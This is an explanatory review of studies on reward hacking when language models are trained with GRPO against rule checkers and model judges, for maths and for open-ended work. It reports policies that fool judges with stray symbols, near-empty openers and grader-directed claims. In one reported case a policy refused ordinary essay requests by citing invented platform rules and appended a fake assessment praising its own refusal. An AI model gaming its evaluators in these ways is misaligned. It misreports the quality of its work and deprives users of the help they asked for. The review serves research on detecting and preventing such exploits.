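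In GRPO, rejecting a correct answer can train the policy to avoid it. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one of them. The average reward is 3/8, so the rejected answer gets the same negative advantage as the wrong ones. If the policy solves a hard problem only once in eight attempts and the checker rejects that solution, all eight answers get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from its success.

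A checker's verdicts depend heavily on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

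### Adding a model judge to the rules

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods in a hybrid verifier. The rules check each answer first, and a language model judges only the answers they reject. This keeps the rules' reliable acceptances and lets the model accept correct answers written in unusual forms.

Their main hybrid used an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On DeepScaleR, the problem set they mostly trained on, the model accepted about half of the correct answers that the rules had wrongly rejected. When it overturned a rejection, it was right 70% of the time. Recall for the whole system rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

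The team then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model without earlier instruction training. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid, which took about a quarter more training time. These scores come from the best checkpoints of individual runs, so some of the 2.3-point difference could be luck. However, a hybrid with another model judge, General-Verifier, also beat rules alone by 1.9 points on a second maths dataset and by 3.6 points on general science.

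Next, Huang and colleagues tried to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On the answers that the rules rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Training a policy against it went well until about iteration 450, when the training reward jumped. The researchers estimated the true reward throughout training by having GPT-4o compare samples of the policy's answers with the references, and this estimate fell steeply towards the end.

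The policy had learned to output a single stray symbol or a long string of random characters, which the judge accepted. The policy's best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely better than with rules alone, and benchmark accuracy later collapsed. On the second maths dataset, training with this judge gave a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On general science, the trained policy scored 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

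A hybrid of rules and a model judge doesn't protect against this. The rules correctly reject a stray symbol given as an answer, but the hybrid then sends the rejected answer to the model judge, whose verdict determines the reward.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because it treats all errors alike. If errors are random, a right answer still earns more than a wrong one on average, by

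1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Flipping 40% of verdicts at random leaves a difference of 0.2, which can be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. A policy can't learn to produce random errors. It can learn to write stray symbols if the judge reliably accepts them, even if such responses were too rare in the judge's test data to affect its measured accuracy.

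### Judges that reason and judges that classify

The fine-tuned judge was a generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas a discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly. To compare the two types, Huang and colleagues took 471 maths problems and paired each with 13 kinds of worthless response, including stray symbols, random text, unsupported claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the grader.

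Fine-tuning had raised the generative judge's average acceptance of these responses from 12.3% to 18.8%. Two sizes of a discriminative verifier called xVerify accepted 0.1% and 0.4%. When the researchers used the larger xVerify model in the hybrid to train a policy, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment for 550 steps. That policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the best generative hybrid.

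Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why generative verifiers may be easier to fool than discriminative ones. A response can influence the reasoning that a generative verifier writes before its verdict, and training purely on right and wrong may teach a discriminative verifier to ignore superficial features. The comparison can't separate these reasons, because the judges also differ in size and training data. The policies trained against General-Verifier, a fine-tuned generative judge, showed no reward hacking, so fine-tuning a generative judge doesn't always lead to exploitation.

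### Judges that accept almost empty responses

A larger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found when a training run failed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions and used Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger, to compare its answers with references. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty.

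On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs were the same stock phrase, which introduces reasoning but has none after it. Nearly all the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase. They paired these with the questions and reference answers of five reasoning benchmarks. None of the responses answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table also gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

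| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with 20,000 added near-empty examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an average of 6.0% and 12.4% of near-empty responses, with worst cases of 37.3% and 57.7%. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how often it makes this mistake. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as often as GPT-4o does, but it accepts more than four times as many near-empty responses. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure true reward, so if it accepted some of the worthless outputs in their study, the real gap between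 training reward and correctness was larger than they reported.

These results favour the second explanation for xVerify's robustness. Zhao and colleagues told the general-purpose judges to answer only yes or no, so there was no written reasoning to influence, and many still failed. But fine-tuning on yes-or-no verdicts cut the average rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

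Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest false positive rate but was a very poor judge of ordinary answers. The rate was high at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, low at 7 to 14 billion and high again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Such a judge would accept any response to a problem it can solve.

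Tests that removed the question from the judge's prompt support this idea. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K's school-level problems. It dropped only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a benchmark of open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

The prompt probably also explains an apparent conflict between the two studies. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of worthless responses. Their usual prompt for off-the-shelf judges leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The two studies also used partly different responses, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a false positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

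To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from the judge's training data and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it as wrong. They then fine-tuned new judges on these examples together with the original 160,000. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, so the judges had learned something more general than rejecting specific phrases.

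As the table shows, most of the improvement over the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B came from the original 160,000 verdicts. The added examples mainly fixed the remaining weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges only on fixed responses and did not report training a policy against one, which would be a harder test because a policy keeps producing new responses and training reinforces any that fool the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that searched for short strings likely to fool a particular judge and achieved false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Such a search finds strings that a policy might never write, so these rates are an upper limit on what to expect from a policy.

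### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

The off-the-shelf judge in the successful hybrid accepted 12.3% of worthless responses, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues guess that their policies weren't strong enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so the risk depends on the product of the two rates, called the exposure:

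exposure = share of the policy's responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The expected number of rewarded responses per training step is the share of responses that use a pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of responses per step. In one run with 256 responses per step, 2.13% of the policy's responses made an unsupported claim of authority, and the judge accepted 61% of these, so about 3.3 were rewarded per step. Another 0.59% asserted that the answer was correct and gave an empty justification. The judge accepted 90% of these, or about 1.4 per step. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, although the judge accepted the other pattern at a higher rate.

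The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with whole-number answers, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. They measured correctness with a hidden exact check. They studied 14 response patterns and counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted responses showing it rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

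The policy almost never wrote these patterns on its own, so the researchers added them by fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning. They used 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless responses. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and its share varied between starting policies. A pattern's frequency therefore didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

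Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure before training. The false positive rate alone correctly predicted this first pattern in 6 runs, and how often the policy produced each pattern alone predicted it in 2. The false positive rate predicted which patterns would be exploited at all nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.974.

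Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Policies never exploited a pattern that started with fewer than about 1.9 rewarded responses per step, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, totalling 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They predicted the right pattern and time window in all six.

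The study tested the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, both before and after fine-tuning. For two of the patterns, the fine-tuned version had false positive rates of 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. When the same starting policies were trained on hard problems, they learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers.

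### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewarded responses per step.

GRPO explains much of this. The version used here computes advantages as in the Olmo example but divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight is

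$$A = \frac{1-q}{s} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where q is the share of responses that the judge accepts and s is the standard deviation. Here are the results for one and for six accepted responses:

| | One accepted in eight | Six accepted in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.463 |
| Advantage of an accepted response | 0.875 / 0.354 = +2.47 | 0.25 / 0.463 = +0.54 |
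| Advantage of a rejected response | −0.125 / 0.354 = −0.35 | −0.75 / 0.463 = −1.62 |

An accepted stray symbol therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement in the first group as in the second, and a rejected one is penalized less. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. In groups like the first, its average advantage is 0.6 × 2.47 − 0.4 × 0.35, or about +1.3. In groups like the second, it is 0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4 × 1.62, or about −0.3. The same pattern becomes more common on hard problems, where its average reward is above the group's, and less common on easy ones.

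The actual contrast was smaller than in this example. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would still be about twice as large. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

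### Blocking a pattern by rule

A developer who notices one of these patterns might add a rule that rejects it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests this in four repeated runs. In two of them, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate. The policy had originally exploited a different pattern first, and it did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, only 10 or 20 training steps later than it had exploited the original one.

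Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted 30% of responses with the predicted pattern, barely more than the 26% it accepted among all the starting policy's responses. As a result, the pattern gained almost nothing, and a different pattern with slightly lower exposure took its place.

A policy that has learned to exploit one pattern may later start exploiting another. Once a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time makes up most of the policy's outputs, the average reward is close to 0.61. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time then has a positive advantage, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. In every run where a second pattern became common, the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure measured before training doesn't predict these later changes, so a developer would have to measure it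 again as the policy changes.

### What happens without planted patterns

The experiments on exposure used one small policy, training runs of 300 steps and a list of known patterns. The planted responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than expected in ordinary data. Three control runs without planted patterns used the most easily fooled judge and hard problems, and none led to exploitation.

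The exposure theory predicts this. Of 174,760 responses from the original policy, only 19 showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, it would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step, about one-seventieth of the level at which exploitation began.

But planting isn't always necessary, since both Huang's and Zhao's policies found their exploits without it. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, after the policy discovered the judge's weakness by itself. The amount of sampling may partly explain the difference, because a policy that generates more responses has more chances to find a rare exploit. By iteration 450, the policy trained by Huang and colleagues had generated roughly 3.7 million responses, compared with 76,800 in a complete run of the exposure study.

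The choice of judge still matters with newer models. The exposure study tested two Qwen judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single stray symbol on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other patterns, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

None of these outputs would convince a person, unlike those that misled the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. Anyone who read a few would notice that the policy had stopped answering, and the sudden drop in response length that Zhao and colleagues saw would be a warning by itself.

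## Model judges that score open-ended work

Failures are harder to measure in essays or medical advice than in maths because the reference judge is usually a stronger model with its own weaknesses. A policy may learn to produce outputs that both the training judge and the reference judge overrate.

### Judges that imitate a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests this with a design borrowed from Gao and colleagues. The reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GRPO to train three small policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the reference judge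 scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were trained by distillation, learning to copy the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's, and its main effect was to stop them from producing malformed outputs.

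Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then dropped. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. KL penalties didn't prevent it either, at any strength tested.

They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge, both while the judge learned to score and while the policy trained against it. The rubrics helped an untrained judge a lot and a trained one slightly, but the policies still went through the same rise and fall.

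### Policies that satisfied both judges by refusing

Reasoning judges at first seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges also earned close to the maximum from their own judges, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising too. Reference scores still declined only for policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. For the larger two, reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, which suggested that the policies had discovered a strategy.

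The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade the task. It then marked its response as finished and added what looked like someone else's assessment, which praised the refusal and cited an invented rule against this exact request. The researchers saw this behavior consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected.

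The reference judge's written reasoning on the essay request shows why this worked. The judge treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, found no adversarial content and gave the response a 9, even though its prompt warned about outputs crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. If they had relied on the scores alone, they would have had good reason to conclude that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking.

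The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard is a widely used benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts. Among the precomputed results, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher (92.4%), while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The benchmark's correction for length and formatting evidently doesn't offset the strategy's effect, since it raised the policy's score from 85.6% to 89.6%.

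On Arena-Hard's other set, which has difficult questions about software, maths and similar subjects, the same policy scored 39.1%. For these questions, the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, which may make a refusal look worse. A second policy, which the researchers trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, still scored 86.2% on these questions, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing. It added requirements to the user's request instead of refusing it. Its own answer met these requirements, the competing answer was likely to miss them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own words.

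The Qwen policies did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so the results don't show that the strategies would also fool judges from other companies. A person who had asked for an essay would notice the refusal at once. In that respect it is more like the near-empty answers that fooled judges that had a reference solution than the arguments that misled people in the study by Wen and colleagues.

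### Agreement scores that fail to predict the outcome

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with a better judge on a fixed set of answers. The experiments above show that this agreement can be a poor predictor of the results of training against the judge. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

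| Judge | Agreement | How the reference judge scored the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low, despite high training reward |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation first | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation first | 89.3 | High at the end |

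The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ in agreement by less than one point, but only one of them, when used for training, produced policies that the reference judge scored highly. Of all the judges, the one with the highest agreement led to reward hacking.

One reason, as with the judges that accepted near-empty answers, is that the test answers came from models that had not been trained against these judges, unlike the answers a policy writes after a thousand steps of optimization.

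Writing out reasoning wasn't enough by itself either. The judges trained only by reinforcement learning did this, but they had never seen the reference judge's reasoning. Length also mattered. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed the worst reward hacking of the three. Those trained with the 200-token judge were better, but on average they didn't match those trained with the 982-token judge.

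*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* concludes that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning can be critical. A less encouraging interpretation of the same results is that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, may also learn its mistakes, such as treating an invented rule as real. A policy that exploits those mistakes then fools both judges. A judge that copies the reference judge less closely makes mistakes of its own, which the reference judge can detect. On this reading, distillation gave the training judge the same weaknesses as the reference judge without making it harder to fool. The experiment can't rule out that the distilled judges were also better in other ways, because its only measures of quality are model judges and the researchers' own reading.

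### When the judge misapplies the rubric

With a rubric, researchers can examine the judge's errors one criterion at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for medical and science questions. All weights in their data are positive, so the rubric formula given at the beginning reduces to the total weight of the credited criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on the verdicts of either a weak or a strong judge. Both judges were compared with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both fields. The training judge and the panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score came from the judges.

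A gap between the two scores could have existed before training, so Mahmoud and his co-authors looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

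Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject the last two, the rate is (3 + 2) / 10 = 50%. If one member accepts the criterion with weight 2, the rate falls to 30%. Because a credit counts as rejected only when all three members reject it, the rate probably understates how much undeserved credit the training judge gives.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward climbed steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. The strong judge therefore made far fewer of the errors that training exploited, though roughly a fifth of new credits were still wrong. It also costs much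 more to run, which is one reason developers keep using weak judges.

Larger policies trained on the weak judge, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the number of mistaken credits stays the same. Once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, it earns fewer new credits that it deserves, so mistaken ones make up a larger share. Criteria that the judge credits, drops and credits again also count as new each time. However, results on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, suggest a real loss of quality. The policy trained on the weak medical judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained on the strong judge reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

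All these figures treat the panel's opinion as the standard. To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which balances precision and recall across "met" and "not met" verdicts and has a perfect score of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, as did gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These results support the ranking of the judges, but the panel is far from a perfect substitute for experts, and by this measure it is no better than the strong training judge. The graded answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how reliable the panel is on answers from a policy that has learned to score well with a judge.

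### Credit for content that isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 mistaken credits in their four main runs, and sorted the explanations into three types of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them, for example the name of a drug without the dose.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge infers something that the answer never says. An answer might recommend a test without giving the reason that the criterion asks for.
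- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or simply an answer on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more answers of the kind that judges already misread, rather than inventing new kinds. Models wrote the explanations and did the sorting, which could account for some of this uniformity.

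In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge needs to see the required content to give credit. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content in place, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credits by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having removed all the relevant content, but the effect is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

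In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Giving an answer credit for content that it doesn't contain can reverse the direction of training. Suppose four answers in a GRPO group earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.65, so the third answer has an advantage of +0.05 and becomes more likely. If 0.2 of its reward was for missing content, its correct reward is 0.5, the average is 0.6, and its advantage is −0.1, so training should have made it less likely.

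MetaRubric changes the reward to prevent this. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. An answer that scores 0.9 for satisfying the requirement, 0 for content and 0.8 for evidence earns nothing for that criterion.

The same judge still gives all three scores, so its content score may also credit content that isn't there. A second check is harder to influence because a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the required facts using only the policy's response. Fan and Yoon kept only questions that this model couldn't answer without the response, so a correct choice suggests that the response contains the fact. A fixed answer key determines whether the choice is correct, which brings part of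 the reward closer to an exact check.

MetaRubric also revises vague criteria during training, based on answers the policy writes. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must not change what the original rubric requires, and it must improve agreement with reference verdicts on separate cases. Without these limits, the rubric could drift towards rewarding whatever the policy already does.

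Compared with ordinary training on a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. The gain on the hard version of HealthBench was 2.5 to 3.2 points. The PubMedQA result is valuable because it doesn't depend on a model's scoring of quality. However, the method also trains on altered versions of each prompt and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, so the gain can't be attributed to the stricter scoring alone.

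### Stopping early and varying the criteria

If answers improve before they get worse, a developer could stop training at the peak. The training judge's score can't be used to find that peak, because it was highest at or near the end of training in all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Checking every stage with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge.

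To compute it, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then compare the probability that the policy gives these answers when it can see the rubric with the probability when it can't:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write what it would if it knew the criteria, even without being given them. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

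The measure works partly because the original model could already follow the rubrics well. When the model saw the criteria, the panel scored its answers 0.75 for medicine and 0.65 for science, higher than any trained policy scored without seeing them. This gives the gap a good and stable target. Stopping by the gap improved panel scores only slightly, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the training reward peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the best panel score, while stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13%.

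Training too long caused much larger losses in another set of experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. They tested the trained models on benchmarks that differed from the training data. The score of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on science fell more than 20 points from its peak. By the end of training, its answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

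Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies a common criterion such as "well-organized" earns a reward only some of the time. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

On average, this doesn't change which answers training favours. Let f be the probability of dropping a criterion, and let c be the amount that a criterion adds to an answer's score relative to the group average. Before GRPO's rescaling, and assuming that each criterion is dropped independently, the answer's advantage has

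$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k c_k \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

If one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four, both have an average advantage of 2 when f = 0.5. The variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The learning signal is therefore noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. The researchers present this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

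The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, in per cent:

| | Peak | Average late in training (steps 400–600) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would produce a much better policy than using dropout and training past the peak. Dropout is most useful when finding the peak isn't practical. Neither study tested dropout together with the self-internalization gap.

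The benefit also varied. For the smallest medical policy, dropping half the criteria made no difference to the late score, and for the larger one, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Each condition had a single training run. A rubric may contain near-duplicates, so one copy of a requirement can remain when the other is dropped. If each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the reference score at every model size.

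Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that gives more weight to the most informative criteria, meaning those on which the answers in a group differ most. The late score on medical questions was 27.0% with this method, lower than with no remedy. They suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is again a model, so its scores may be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference judge would shift its scores by a constant amount and couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. That is true, but a judge's errors may change as the policy changes. This happened when invented rules caused gpt-oss-120b to score answers incorrectly, although that error raised the reference score. In this case, the answers were repetitive and too long, which supports the reference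 judge's lower scores.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare answers from the original policy with answers from the policy trained on the strong medical judge, once with the rubric and once without it.

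With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the trained policy had gained and lost:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, an answer with one or two errors scores two points higher than one with three or four, so a loss of 0.85 points means very roughly one more false claim per answer.

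The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Mahmoud and his co-authors classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they have a harder time listing every way it might be misleading or bloated. During training, the policy met more of the criteria asking for content (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the others (from 51.6% to 49.6%). In the medical run with the strong judge, answers grew to 2.8 times their original length.

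Longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones. The policy's error rate need not have risen, since at the same rate an answer with twice as many claims has twice as many errors. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and haven't tested whether giving more weight to correctness would fix the problem.

The assessment without a rubric isn't neutral either. Its panel was told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so it was bound to be harder on the trained policy. Someone who mainly wanted a thorough answer might accept some of the lost concision, but additional errors in medical advice are harder to defend.

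Moving from the weak judge to the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the trained policy still did not beat the original in either field when judged without the rubric. The self-internalization gap does not detect this problem because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. Under the strong judges, the gap kept improving until the end of training.

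*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes this kind of omission by changing the rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the answer has a serious flaw. A third then rewrites the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a final review checks that the useful criteria are still there. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, the initial rubric might give full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, while the repaired rubric would also check the location.

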